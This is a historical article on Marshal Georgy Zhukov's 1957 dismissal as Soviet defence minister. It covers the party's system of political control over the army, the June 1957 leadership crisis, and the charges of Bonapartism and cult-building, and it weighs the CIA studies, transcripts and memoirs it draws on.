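# Marshal Zhukov's removal in 1957 and the Soviet party's fear of military Bonapartism

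## Zhukov, the party and political control of the Soviet army before 1957

Georgy Konstantinovich Zhukov (1896–1974) was a Marshal of the Soviet Union and the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War. He became defence minister in February 1955. On 26 October 1957 the Soviet leadership dismissed him, and a week later the Communist Party published a resolution accusing him of eliminating party control in the armed forces, building a cult around himself and leaning towards adventurism in foreign policy. Party speakers soon compared him to Napoleon Bonaparte, the general who ended the French Revolution by taking power. Historians still disagree about whether the leaders had grounds to fear Zhukov, or whether Nikita Khrushchev, the party's First Secretary, was getting rid of an ally who had grown too powerful.

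In the Soviet Union the Communist Party decided policy and the ministries carried it out. The party's Central Committee, which had well over a hundred full members, formally chose and removed the top leaders at full meetings called plenums. The Presidium, a small inner body, ruled both party and state day to day. It was called the Politburo before 1952 and again after 1966. The defence minister was not automatically a member of the Presidium, and the party kept its own organisation inside the army.

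Much of the contemporary English-language evidence about that organisation comes from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Its analysts read the Soviet military press closely and drew on defectors and diplomats, but they had no access to party archives, and their accounts conflict on several points.

### Zhukov's career to 1956

*Who gets the dacha?*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick's review of a biography of Zhukov, treats his rise as a typical Soviet success story. A cobbler's son from a village eighty miles from Moscow, he trained as a furrier, fought as a conscript cavalryman in the First World War, and joined the Red Army in 1918 and the party a year later. By 1938 he commanded a corps. Stalin's purges of 1937–38 killed many of his superiors, which helped officers of his rank advance. In 1939 he won national fame by defeating the Japanese at Khalkhin-Gol, on the Mongolian border.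 In the war with Germany he held commands at Leningrad, Moscow and Berlin, co-ordinated the Soviet forces at Stalingrad, and from August 1942 served as Stalin's deputy supreme commander. He accepted the German surrender in Berlin in May 1945 and rode a white horse at the victory parade in Red Square that June.

Part of this reputation rests on Zhukov's memoirs, and Hiroaki Kuromiya's *Review Essay on Georgy Zhukov. Marshal of Victory* gives reasons to read them warily. Zhukov wrote that he arrived at Khalkhin-Gol on 5 June 1939, but he was already reporting to Moscow from there on 30 May. He never mentioned the chief of staff whom Kuromiya calls the architect of the decisive offensive. The same caution applies to what Zhukov wrote about politics.

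Stalin turned on Zhukov within a year of the victory. In 1946 Zhukov lost his seat on the Central Committee and his command of the ground forces, and went to run the Odessa military district. In 1948 Stalin sent him further away, to the Urals. Kuromiya argues that Zhukov's popularity alarmed Stalin, who saw him as a political challenger. According to the CIA's *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959), Zhukov returned to Moscow sometime in 1951 and became a candidate member of the Central Committee in October 1952, while Stalin was still alive. The 1951 date is a guess, since the Soviet press did not report a move, and CIA analysts had earlier thought he was back by 1950. He reappeared in public only after Stalin's death in March 1953, when he became a first deputy defence minister and, as CIA (1955) analysts noticed, his name began to appear in reports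 of Moscow receptions.

Three months later he took part in the arrest of Lavrenty Beria, which gave the army a role in the succession. Beria controlled the security police and its troops, and his colleagues in the Presidium, including Khrushchev, feared that he would use these forces against them. The Kremlin's guards answered to Beria, so his colleagues turned to the army. Officers arrested him at a meeting of the Presidium on 26 June 1953. The CIA's *Recent Developments in Political Status of Soviet Armed Forces*, a study finished in September 1955, cites a witness who saw tanks in central Moscow that evening, reportedly from the Kantemirovskaya Division. The same witness had heard that Beria was planning a coup for the following day. According to this account, the commander of the Moscow Military District, General Artemyev, had agreed to send his own troops out of the city on manoeuvres,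 and Nikolai Bulganin, then defence minister, countered by bringing in the Kantemirovskaya Division and troops from Belorussia. The account of the plot is hearsay. Artemyev did fall into disgrace, which is consistent with the story, but he could also have been disgraced on suspicion alone.

Zhukov claimed to have arrested Beria himself. Kuromiya notes that Beria's son Sergo contradicted this, writing that Zhukov told him many years later he had played no part in it, direct or indirect. Sergo is a weak witness because he was defending his father, and Fitzpatrick, like most historians, accepts that Zhukov took part. The size of his role matters less for what followed than the party leaders' need for soldiers to settle a quarrel among themselves. In December a tribunal under another marshal, Ivan Konev, condemned Beria to death. The CIA's *Politics and the Soviet Army*, written in March 1954,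 concluded that the leadership had probably secured the officers' support by giving them more freedom within their own establishment. Promotions followed, and the security services slightly loosened their control over daily life in the army.

In February 1955 Georgy Malenkov, the premier since Stalin's death, lost his post. Bulganin succeeded him, and Zhukov took Bulganin's place as defence minister. Zhukov was a career soldier, whereas Bulganin had spent the war as the party's representative beside the generals and owed his marshal's rank to politics. *Time*'s *Russia* column remarked that a real soldier at last held the top military post, though Marshal Vasilevsky, also a career officer, had headed the War Ministry until 1953. That summer Zhukov was one of the four leading Soviet figures at the Geneva summit, although many men outside the delegation outranked him in the government. CIA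 analysts in 1955 saw signs that the party was already limiting his prestige by belittling some of his wartime successes and building up Konev as a counterweight. In February 1956 he nevertheless became a candidate member of the Presidium, which allowed him to attend and speak but not to vote.

### Bonapartism

Party speakers later accused Zhukov of Bonapartism, a word with a long history in the communist movement. On 9 November 1799, or 18 Brumaire in the French revolutionary calendar, General Napoleon Bonaparte began the coup that overthrew France's elected government. When the deputies resisted on the second day, his soldiers drove them from their hall. Bonaparte had made his career in the revolution's wars. He kept much of what the revolution had done, including its redistribution of land, but ended its political life and became emperor five years after the coup.

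Karl Marx developed a theory of Bonapartism in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). Its subject was Napoleon's nephew, the elected president of France, who dissolved the National Assembly by force in December 1851 and soon made himself emperor too. Marx thought the nephew a mediocrity and attributed his success to a deadlock between classes. The propertied middle class no longer felt able to rule through parliament and preferred a strong hand to disorder. The workers had been beaten in 1848. The peasants, scattered over millions of small farms and unable to organise, looked up to a master who would protect them. A large bureaucracy and army stood over all three, and whoever commanded these could appear to stand above every class. In Marxist usage, Bonapartism came to mean personal rule of this kind by a strongman, typically a general, who takes power from the revolution that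 raised him.

The Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, compared their revolution with the French one and expected to face the same dangers. They governed a peasant country, and they had won a civil war with a huge army led largely by former tsarist officers. Leon Trotsky, who built that army as war commissar from 1918, was the first they suspected of Bonapartism. While Lenin was dying, Trotsky's rivals feared that he would use the army to take Lenin's place, and in January 1925 they made him give up the commissariat. He did not try to use his troops. In exile he called Stalin's regime a Bonapartism of officials and police.

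In June 1937 a secret court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the most gifted Soviet commanders of the 1930s, and seven other senior officers on false charges of conspiring with Germany against the Soviet leadership. They were shot within hours. A Soviet court cleared Tukhachevsky in January 1957, nine months before Zhukov's removal.

Neither man had tried to seize power, and the army as a whole had been no more threatening. In its 1954 study, the CIA found no case in which the armed forces had successfully intervened as one body in a Soviet political crisis, and described a habit of division and inaction at such moments. The party's fear therefore did not depend on evidence of a plot. On Marx's account, a commander becomes dangerous once he has a popular name and an army that looks to him ahead of the party, whatever he intends. A leader who accused a general of Bonapartism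 could mean that he was planning a coup, or only that he was becoming too independent to be safe, and did not have to say which.

### The four channels of control

The party guarded against this danger by being present at every level of the army. Its highest channel was the Main Political Directorate, which ran political work in all the forces and was headed from 1953 by Colonel General Aleksey Zheltov. The directorate was part of the Defence Ministry but also worked as a department of the Central Committee. Zheltov was therefore the minister's deputy for political affairs, yet he could take a complaint about the minister straight to the party's leaders. In the 1959 study, the CIA judged that the directorate's Central Committee status gave it wide immunity from the minister. Nobody had tested the limits of that immunity, because before Zhukov in June 1957 no career soldier had been a full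 member of the Presidium, where he could press the question from inside.

The directorate's work went well beyond political indoctrination. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) reported that by then it also checked that the army carried out party decisions, supervised the military newspapers, and helped select and assess both political and military officers. Its work in the 1950s was probably much the same.

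Political officers, unit party organisations and security service informers were the three other channels, and they operated within the units. A regiment of about 1954, commanded by a colonel, shows how they fitted together.

The colonel commanding a regiment took military orders from the division commander and gave orders to his battalion commanders. His deputy for political affairs, the *zampolit*, worked beside him. The CIA's *Duties and Responsibilities of Political Officers* (1951), which the agency circulated without evaluating, gives the most concrete picture of the *zampolit*'s position. The division's political officer chose him, and he chose the battalions' political officers. He counted as the colonel's subordinate but took his orders from the division's political section. He planned the regiment's political lessons, gave lectures, directed the party and youth organisers, and looked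 after the club and library. Twice a month he wrote a report on the regiment's morale and political condition, which gave his superiors an account that the colonel had not written.

Political officers also criticized commanders to their faces. The informant for the 1951 report thought the political officer was in practice the colonel's superior, free to tell him to drink less or train his troops harder. This probably overstates the political officers' power in the mid-1950s. CIA analysts wrote in 1955 that a 1951 directive had confined political officers strictly to political work, and that by 1954 there were political officers only down to the battalion, no longer the company. But even in 1959 the agency described a political deputy whose double loyalty often led him to interfere in the commander's work, especially training.

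The unit party organisation was a separate body made up of every party member in the regiment, including the colonel and his deputy. Marshal Vasilevsky stated in 1952 that 86.4 per cent of officers and generals belonged to the party or its youth league, the Komsomol. Conscripts who joined either one mostly joined the Komsomol, because they were too young for the party. The party organisation held meetings, spread propaganda, sent delegates to higher party conferences, and could discipline most of its members. It elected its own secretary, but the political officer nominated him. Unlike a Soviet factory's party organisation, which was supposed to check whether managers carried out the plan, the regiment's had no right to check how the colonel carried out his orders.

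The sources disagree on whether soldiers could criticise their commanders at party meetings. In the 1955 study, the CIA relied on members of military party organisations who said that they could not, because criticism might undermine discipline. In 1959 the CIA found nothing in the party statutes or the army's 1951 service regulations that exempted commanders from criticism, and treated Zhukov's later order forbidding it as practically without precedent. Both accounts can be true if the first describes what soldiers dared to do and the second what the rules allowed. *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes commanders as open to criticism from subordinates of all ranks, which suggests that practice had come to match the rules by the 1960s.

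The security service worked in secret from the other two. Officers of its special departments, which belonged to the KGB from 1954, hunted for spies and monitored the political reliability of the troops through informers whom the colonel did not know. They reported to the KGB through a separate chain, so neither the colonel nor his political officer could stop a report about himself. Beria's fall did not break this network. In 1955 the CIA believed it was as active as before, with its files intact. Khrushchev had apparently picked the KGB's chairman, Ivan Serov. Zhukov and Serov had served together in occupied Germany and, according to reports that reached the CIA, thoroughly disliked each other.

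The power to remove people was also divided. The colonel could give his deputy orders but could not dismiss him, since the post belonged to the political section above. The deputy could not dismiss the colonel either, but he could damage his career, because a commander's promotion depended on a good political assessment. Writing about 1980, the CIA stressed that a political officer also needed his commander's co-operation to succeed and advance, and that the two men usually avoided open conflict to protect their careers. The Defence Ministry posted officers, but the party leadership had to approve appointments to the most senior commands.

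As a further check, commanders of armies and larger formations shared the larger decisions with a military council that included the head of their political department. The 1951 report describes a political member of the council at army level who answered only to the Central Committee and whom the commanding general feared. The 1980 study describes a milder arrangement, in which a member who disagreed with the council could take his objection to the next level up.

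These controls made the army less efficient. The RAND paper describes a system of overlapping and rival authorities in which officers never quite knew where they stood, and argues that party leaders understood the damage to morale and accepted it. The overlap was useful for preventing a coup, because an officer who wanted to move his regiment against the government would have had to hide his plan from his deputy, from the party members around him and from informers he could not identify.

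### One-man command

But the party itself professed a principle that conflicted with this, one-man command (*yedinonachalie*). The CIA's *'One-Man Command' in the New Soviet Party Program* (1961) defined it as sole command of a unit together with personal responsibility, to the party and the government, for the unit's readiness, training, indoctrination and morale. The army had declared it the norm in 1925, though political commissars stayed on to run political instruction.

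At times the party in effect suspended commanders' sole authority over their units by making military orders invalid without a commissar's signature. The party ended this system in 1940, after the army's poor showing against Finland, restored the commissars when Germany invaded in 1941, and abolished them for good in October 1942. The 1941 order, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army*, made the commissar responsible for every military task "equally with the commander", a standing no political officer had after 1942.

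Pressure to give commanders more authority began well before Zhukov became minister. Vasilevsky told the party congress of October 1952 that their authority had grown in recent years. In February 1953 Marshal Leonid Govorov called for one-man leadership in the army newspaper *Red Star*, which the CIA considered rare for a marshal of his standing. In January 1955, a month before Zhukov's appointment, the same paper ran an article whose title stated that party work should be subordinate to a unit's readiness for battle.

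Neither the slogan nor the regulations made clear what one-man command meant for the political officer. A commander answered for his troops' political education, but others chose and instructed the officer who organised it. To a professional soldier, the obvious remedy was to put the political officer fully under the commander. In the ministry, the same reasoning would have put Zheltov's directorate fully under the minister, and the Central Committee would have lost its own department inside the army.

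## How Zhukov was removed between June and November 1957

### The June crisis

Zhukov helped Khrushchev keep his post four months before Khrushchev dismissed him. By June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium wanted to remove Khrushchev as First Secretary. Their leaders were Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had all been close to Stalin and had lost ground since 1955. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes at the party congress of February 1956, and they feared that he would next hold them to account for their part in those crimes. They also resented that he often acted without consulting them. Bulganin, the premier, sided with them, as did Kliment Voroshilov, the ceremonial head of state, and two deputy premiers, Maksim Saburov and Mikhail Pervukhin. The party later called the seven the anti-party group.

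The group needed an ally who commanded armed men. Abramova (2013), drawing on party archives in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, argues that only the army could provide one. The interior minister owed his post to Khrushchev, and the group distrusted Serov, the KGB chairman, and planned to dismiss him. They therefore courted Zhukov and told him that he should long ago have become a full member of the Presidium. Zhukov talked with several of them. In the unedited record of the June plenum, he admitted that he had proposed Serov's removal himself, a remark that somebody later crossed out. Khrushchev assured the plenum that he had known about Zhukov's meetings with the group and that their purpose was to find out what its members were thinking. That explanation suited both men, but Zhukov would have behaved in much the same way if he had been keeping his options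 open.

The group planned to finish the matter in one afternoon. On Tuesday 18 June two of Khrushchev's supporters in the Presidium were away, and Zhukov, still only a candidate member, was at an exercise some 65 kilometres from Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, told the plenum that Bulganin had let Zhukov leave the city so that he would miss the meeting. The conspirators asked Khrushchev for an unscheduled session to discuss the speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. When it opened at about four o'clock, Malenkov proposed that Bulganin take the chair and that they discuss Khrushchev's conduct instead. The proposal passed six to two.

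Zhukov returned by car at 120 kilometres an hour and arrived late. He joined Anastas Mikoyan, the only full member present who sided with Khrushchev, in demanding that the Presidium wait until everyone could attend. After a long argument, Zhukov said Khrushchev's supporters would walk out if it did not wait, and Bulganin postponed the session until the next day.

### Furtseva's part

Most biographers credit this delay to Khrushchev's resourcefulness. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, gives much of the credit to Ekaterina Furtseva, who ran the Moscow city party and was the only woman in the leadership. Brown compared the official transcript of the June plenum with the stenographers' original text, which Russian archivists published in 1998. In the original, Brezhnev recalled the leaders gathering shortly before three o'clock to meet some Hungarian journalists. He said Mikoyan whispered to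 Furtseva that the talk of Leningrad was a cover for something else. Brezhnev asked what they should do, and she replied that they must get Zhukov. In the official version, which Brezhnev helped to edit, he and Furtseva make the decision together.

Several people outside the leadership heard similar stories. In the autumn of 1957 a New York columnist reported that Furtseva had summoned Central Committee members to Moscow, and a British correspondent wrote that she had alerted senior officers. Paul-Henri Spaak, the secretary-general of NATO, said in 1960 that she had found Zhukov, who then sent out the aircraft. But all of them were passing on rumours from Moscow, possibly the same one.

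Mikoyan wrote in his memoirs that it was he who had saved Khrushchev and that Furtseva lacked authority, though he was competing for the same credit. The stronger objection is Abramova's conclusion that nobody can now establish who summoned Zhukov, because the plenum heard that Brezhnev, Malenkov and Malenkov's ally Dmitry Shepilov had all called him. Both sides were waiting for him. Brown therefore has good evidence that Furtseva quickly saw that Khrushchev needed Zhukov, but much weaker evidence that her call brought him. Whoever called him, his arrival made the difference that afternoon.

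### The aircraft and the plenum

The Presidium argued until Friday, 21 June. On 19 June Zhukov produced documents from the archives of the Supreme Court's military collegium that tied Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich to Stalin's executions. According to participants, he was the first to call them an anti-party group. But he agreed when the majority proposed abolishing Khrushchev's post of First Secretary, and suggested making him a secretary for general matters. With the non-voting candidates and secretaries included, the two sides were roughly equal, and neither could force a decision.

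Khrushchev's supporters needed to assemble the full Central Committee, which could overrule the Presidium. Most of its members backed him, but many lived far from Moscow. The Defence Ministry and the KGB sent aircraft to collect them, and accounts of the crisis agree that Zhukov authorised the military flights. Meanwhile, Furtseva rallied the members who lived in Moscow and is said to have spoken for hours in the Presidium to gain time.

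On 21 June a delegation came to the Presidium's door on behalf of 56 Central Committee members. It was led by Nikolai Ignatov, a provincial party leader, and Marshal Konev, by then Zhukov's first deputy. The sight of officers alarmed Khrushchev's opponents in the Presidium, and some of them shouted that tanks would come next. Khrushchev told the plenum that Zhukov had objected to this as slander, because tanks could move only on Zhukov's order. Mikoyan remembered the remark as Zhukov's reply to a taunt from Molotov. Zhukov probably meant it to calm them, but in October Mikoyan cited it against him.

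The group had lost its advantage by the time the plenum opened the next day. The plenum lasted until 29 June. Mikhail Suslov, a Central Committee secretary, spoke first and Zhukov second. Zhukov again set out the evidence on Stalin's executions, which put the group itself under accusation. The plenum removed the group's leaders from the Central Committee and promoted Zhukov and Furtseva to full membership of the Presidium. Zhukov recalled that during the crisis Khrushchev had begged him to save the situation and promised never to forget him, but no one else reported this conversation.

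Historians disagree about how much the army mattered. Abramova calls it decisive, whereas CIA analysts judged in 1959 that Western observers had greatly exaggerated Zhukov's personal role. The official transcript is a poor guide because its editors cut more than three dozen of his interjections but also added his name to Suslov's opening report, which had not mentioned him. The sources do show that he came when Khrushchev needed him, supplied damaging documents and helped to provide transport, but he used no troops.

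Zhukov's account of what he had threatened changed with each telling. At the June plenum he said that Khrushchev's supporters had been ready to leave the Presidium and go to the Central Committee, and someone later inserted a phrase about telling the people into the transcript. At party meetings in July he claimed to have warned the group that he would appeal to the people and the army, who would support him. In October he told the Central Committee that he had meant the army's party organisations, and admitted that he had wanted to praise himself a little. Other speakers said that he had never made the threat in the Presidium. Abramova infers that he had threatened only a walkout, which fits the earliest evidence best. But in July, party members had heard their defence minister claim that he could turn to the army in a quarrel among the leaders.

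### Zhukov's absence in October

On 4 October 1957 Zhukov left Moscow for Yugoslavia, whose defence minister had visited the Soviet Union in June. On the way he stopped at Yalta to see Khrushchev, who was on holiday there. Neither man is known to have shown any sign of a break. On 7 October, back in Moscow, Khrushchev told James Reston of the *New York Times*, unprompted, that he was disappointed the United States had rejected a visit by Zhukov. Khrushchev may have been hiding a plan to remove Zhukov, or he may not have had one yet.

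On 12 October the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Zhukov would go on to Albania. CIA analysts considered two explanations but could not choose between them. The leaders might have told him to stay away longer while they decided what to do, or Zhukov, who had grown noticeably more self-assured that summer, might have extended the trip himself and refused to return until they settled his quarrel with Zheltov. The original visit had an ordinary diplomatic purpose, so the evidence better supports the view that Khrushchev took advantage of Zhukov's absence than that he arranged it.

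By 16 October Western observers in Moscow were reporting unusual traffic around the Kremlin and rumours that the Central Committee was in session. The CIA concluded that the leaders were holding smaller meetings at party headquarters. On 16 October *Red Star* ran an editorial on the party's role in guiding and supervising the military. Zhukov flew from Belgrade to Albania the next day.

Two days later the Central Committee sent out a secret letter criticising the Defence Ministry's leadership for poor political training in the armed forces. The letter did not name Zhukov. The CIA took this as a sign that the leaders had not yet decided his fate, though the omission also spared commanders from having to choose too early between the party and their minister. The Central Committee also reportedly ordered the ministry to give the head of the Main Political Directorate a seat on its highest military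 council. During the same weeks the directorate's title changed from the Main Political Directorate of the Ministry of Defence to the Main Political Directorate of the Soviet Army and Navy. Some observers thought the party had removed it from the ministry, but the CIA found from later protocol lists that it had kept its former status.

At least one commander resisted. Khrushchev complained that the head of a military district in Central Asia had refused to come back from holiday to distribute the letter and had told his chief political officer to do nothing about it. The CIA thought this was probably General Luchinsky, who soon lost command of the Turkestan district. This was the only change of district commander that the agency could connect directly with Zhukov's fall.

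On the nights of 22, 23 and 24 October, Western military attachés saw large numbers of senior officers going in and out of the Kremlin. The CIA therefore dated the decision to dismiss Zhukov to 22 October or just before. It estimated that Khrushchev spoke to the party organisation of the Moscow Military District on 24 and 25 October. He now attacked Zhukov by name for overvaluing one-man command, trying to have Zheltov removed, and keeping the Central Committee and his own subordinates apart. The dates of these closed meetings come from attachés and informants, not minutes, so they could be off by a day or two.

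Zhukov landed in Moscow on Saturday 26 October and went straight from the airport to the Kremlin, where the leaders told him he was no longer minister. The meeting was apparently stormy. The party leaders had postponed their arrival at an Iranian reception that evening from six o'clock to seven, but did not appear until eight. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, a strong supporter of Khrushchev, replaced Zhukov. TASS reported the change in a few words and left out the customary phrase about a transfer to other work.

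By the time Zhukov came home, Khrushchev had put his case to the officers who might have helped Zhukov, and they had had a week to learn from the letter that the party was displeased with the ministry. Zhukov had spent these weeks abroad, unable to answer the charges or easily find out who still supported him. The leaders had used soldiers against Beria in 1953, but they could hardly order the army to arrest its own minister, so they used the party's authority over individual officers.

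### The plenum and the resolution

The dismissal took away Zhukov's ministry but left him in the Presidium and the Central Committee. Khrushchev needed a plenum to remove him from these bodies, which explains at least part of the delay that puzzled foreign observers. CIA analysts also suggested, without direct evidence, that Khrushchev had spent the week trying to persuade Zhukov to accept a lesser post, so that the leadership could avoid a public quarrel just before the fortieth anniversary of the revolution. On 29 October Khrushchev told guests at a Turkish embassy reception that Zhukov would get work suited to his experience. The Spectator's *Portrait of the Week* (1957) reported a less reassuring remark by Khrushchev, that "in life one cell must die, another take its place".

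The Central Committee met on 28 and 29 October, though the CIA thought the meeting had lasted until the 30th or 31st because the letter describing it went out on 1 November. Marshals Malinovsky, Konev, Rokossovsky, Sokolovsky, Yeremenko, Timoshenko and Biryuzov all spoke against Zhukov, as did Admiral Gorshkov, the head of the navy. According to one report, the party polled the officers separately, and they voted unanimously for his removal. In a statement later printed in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, Zhukov said he had not accepted the charges against him in 1946 but this time admitted his mistakes and would correct them. The committee expelled him from the Presidium and the Central Committee, though not from the party, and told the party secretariat to find him another job. The public learned of this on 2 November, and *Pravda* printed the resolution the next day, along with an article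 by Konev attacking Zhukov. By then party meetings were already endorsing the decision, and every military district later held one.

Foreign journalists had little information during these days. *Zhukov News Released* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 4 November, stated that nobody had seen Zhukov in Moscow since his return and that he was presumably at home. It predicted that Sokolovsky, one of his closest associates, would be the next to fall, and listed Rokossovsky's recent appointment to command the Transcaucasus district among the changes at the top. But both marshals had just denounced Zhukov. The CIA explained Rokossovsky's appointment as a way to put pressure on Turkey, which Moscow was accusing of planning an attack on Syria. Rokossovsky did not appear in the district until 6 November.

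Much better evidence became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Georgiĭ Zhukov* (2001), a Russian edition of the October plenum transcript and other documents, is the fullest record of what the leaders said against him and how he replied. But his accusers organised the plenum and had dismissed him before it opened, and the officers who spoke had careers to protect. Party practice also let speakers correct their remarks before officials prepared a final text. The transcript is therefore strong evidence of what the party wanted its members to believe, but weaker evidence of what Zhukov had done. His own admissions need the same caution, since he had good reason to seek lenient treatment.

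The CIA's 1959 study was not written to justify the dismissal, but its analysts lacked access to the archives and admitted filling several gaps with speculation. The memoirs come from people with something to defend. Khrushchev barely mentioned Zhukov's help in June, while Mikoyan and Zhukov each claimed to have rescued Khrushchev.

### Retirement and partial return

Zhukov never received the job he had been promised. The government retired him on a pension early in 1958, at the age of 61, although Soviet marshals usually remained on the active list for life. In June 1959 the CIA still had only rumours of his retirement. He lived mostly at his dacha outside Moscow. Official histories of the war gave him little space, and the press stopped mentioning him except to criticise him. The KGB reported his private conversations to the leadership, and in 1963 the Presidium had Brezhnev and other officials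 warn him to stop speaking ill of it.

In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues, now led by Brezhnev, removed him. In May 1965 the new leaders invited Zhukov to the celebrations for the twentieth anniversary of the victory over Germany. The audience in the Kremlin applauded at the mention of his name, and the next day he watched the parade from Lenin's mausoleum. But the party gave him no post and did not withdraw the resolution of 1957. Censors altered his memoirs before they appeared in 1969, and the book covered the war but not his time as minister. He also wrote a chapter on the political struggles of the 1950s, including his account of June 1957. He died in June 1974, and Abramova published the chapter in a Russian archival journal in 1999.

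## The party's case that Zhukov was heading for personal rule

In 1957 the party leaders argued that Zhukov had gathered powers that no one person should hold at once, though they did not publicly accuse him of planning a coup. As defence minister he commanded the troops, whose strength Western governments put at about four million. Since June he had also had a full vote in the Presidium, which set policy for those troops. And he wanted the Main Political Directorate, whose officers watched the army for the party, to take its orders from him. He could then have controlled what the other leaders learned about the army and voted on their decisions about it.

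The June crisis gave party leaders a reason to take the danger seriously. TIME's *How the Deed Was Done* (November 1957) argued that a minister who could throw his tanks behind Khrushchev could later throw them against him. At the October plenum, Mikoyan drew a similar lesson from Zhukov's remark that tanks moved only on his order, and objected that the Central Committee, not a minister, should decide this. Zhukov may only have been describing the chain of command, but his accusers were worried that it ended with him.

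The party could support its case with its long-standing doctrine of party control over the military. Kletskov's *The October 1957 Plenum of the Central Committee* (1962) set out this doctrine much as the party taught it to its officers. Kletskov was a political officer and wrote the work as a thesis at Tartu State University in Soviet Estonia. He traced the doctrine to December 1918, when some people suggested in the party press that a few individuals were running the war department according to their own views. The Central Committee ruled that the department, like every other, followed the party's general directives and worked under the committee's direct control. Kletskov also rejected the Western idea that an army should stay out of politics. He thought capitalists used it to hide their own rule over the soldiers, and cited a letter of October 1941 in which Winston Churchill told his war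 minister to end political discussions among the troops.

Kletskov's history also contains an argument against the accusers. He explained that the party first sent commissars into the Red Army because it had to employ former tsarist officers, many of whom it expected to betray it. Mikhail Frunze, who succeeded Trotsky as war commissar, called the commissars "our proletarian eye". By 1957 most officers were Communists themselves, so the original reason for watching them had largely gone. The accusers therefore had to rely instead on the fear that a loyal Communist general might come to put himself above the party.

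### Abolishing party control

In its resolution, as translated in The Press, the Central Committee accused Zhukov of "abolishing the leadership and control of the party and government" over the armed forces. Konev made a narrower charge in *Pravda*, writing that Zhukov had reduced the army's party organisations to purely educational forums, according to the summary in N.Z. Press Association's *Admission of Mistakes*. Konev meant that they could still give lectures but could no longer call a commander to account.

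Suslov opened the plenum with a report on behalf of the Presidium, in which he argued that Zhukov had been separating the army from the party. As evidence, he cited Zhukov's orders limiting the political officers and the criticism of commanders. Speakers also repeated Zhukov's contemptuous remarks about political officers, including one that after forty years of chatter they had lost their sense of smell, like old cats. Zhukov admitted that he had underrated political work but denied that he had wanted to cut the army off from the party.

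Suslov had his own quarrel with Zhukov. An American correspondent in Moscow heard that Zhukov and Zheltov had clashed in August over how to explain the June plenum to the troops. By this account, Zhukov accused Zheltov of insubordination, Zheltov complained to Khrushchev, and Khrushchev asked Suslov to look into it. Zhukov then told Suslov to keep out of defence matters. The correspondent also heard that at a meeting of the Presidium with the high command, Zhukov had tartly reminded Khrushchev that he, Zhukov, knew how to run the army. Another Western journalist reported that Zhukov had objected to reading the party's letter on the anti-party group to the occupation troops because it would damage discipline. A senior subordinate, presumably Zheltov, had it read anyway, and Zhukov dismissed him. Zheltov was still in office that autumn, so at least the report of his dismissal is wrong or exaggerated.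 But in both of the correspondent's stories, Zhukov tells the party secretary responsible for the matter that the army is not his business. If either is even roughly true, it is the accusers' best evidence on this charge.

The accusers also claimed Zhukov had stopped his subordinates from approaching the Central Committee. Khrushchev told party members in the Moscow Military District that Zhukov had schemed to keep Zheltov from becoming a candidate member of the committee. He also said General Sergei Shtemenko had lost his post as head of military intelligence because he had reported only to Zhukov. On 29 October the Moscow correspondent of the London *Daily Worker*, a communist newspaper with good contacts, wrote that political officers in particular could not reach the committee.

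The CIA found this charge partly plausible. Zhukov could not have cut Malinovsky, Sokolovsky or Gorshkov off from the Central Committee, because they were members. But the 1956 party congress had elected no political officers to it, so those officers relied on others to pass on their complaints. Zheltov could do that through his directorate, and evidently did, because the leaders heard his side of the dispute. Zhukov had not stopped him by October, though Khrushchev said Zhukov had tried to have him removed.

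Zhukov could have answered that the party had agreed with him only six months earlier. In April 1957 the Central Committee issued instructions to the army's party organisations that barred criticism of commanders' orders at party meetings. After the plenum, speakers at military party meetings claimed that the committee had written these instructions to repair the damage Zhukov had done. CIA analysts found no sign that anyone had read them that way in the spring or early summer, when they looked like a victory for him.

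CIA analysts believed that Zhukov never disputed the party's supreme authority over the armed forces. He wanted to run the political apparatus because he thought it wasted his troops' time. His accusers did not have to prove a worse motive, because a minister who took over the apparatus to make training more efficient would have been as free to silence it as one preparing a coup.

### The cult of Zhukov

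In 1956 Khrushchev used the phrase "cult of personality" for Stalin's glorification of himself, and Soviet politicians soon used it against each other. *The Anti-Party Group*, an essay on the June crisis, recounts that Khrushchev's opponents accused him of promoting a cult of his own. In October the Central Committee accused Zhukov of helping "sycophants and flatterers" to build a cult around him in the army. It said that by exaggerating his part in the war he had belittled the Soviet people, the other commanders, the political workers and the party.

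The best-known example was a painting of Zhukov on a white horse, liberating Berlin. At the Moscow Military District's meeting on 24 October, and again in Konev's article, his accusers said that he had wanted to display it. Suslov told the plenum that it looked like an icon of St George, the saint Zhukov was named after. It was probably the one Vasily Yakovlev painted in 1946, nine years before Zhukov became minister. The horse was a reference to the victory parade of 1945. Wanting to display the painting was vain, but it is weak evidence that Zhukov wanted to rule.

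Zhukov's visit to Leningrad in July 1957 gave the accusers better material. He arrived two weeks after the plenum that made him a full member of the Presidium, and crowds turned out, apparently of their own accord, to cheer him. In speeches on 14 and 15 July, he said a good deal about his part in defeating Germany, and at a factory he attacked the anti-party group more harshly than any leader had before. He accused its members of obstructing efforts to hold to account those mainly responsible for the crimes of Stalin's time. He also said they had lost the right to call themselves legitimate party members, although the June plenum had left them in the party. The newspapers reported a long speech but printed a fairly short, disjointed text, and the CIA suspected that editors had cut stronger passages.

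Isaac Deutscher, a Polish-born historian in London and biographer of Stalin, treated the visit as a bid for the leadership in *Did Zhukov Carry De-Stalinisation Too Far?* (1957). He wrote that, while Khrushchev and Bulganin were away in Czechoslovakia, Zhukov had demanded trials for those who had conducted the purges of the 1930s. Khrushchev had run the party in Moscow and then in Ukraine during those purges, so a full inquiry could have implicated him too. *The New Leader*, an American magazine, similarly wrote in *The Fall of Zhukov* that Zhukov had insisted on severe measures against those responsible for the terror.

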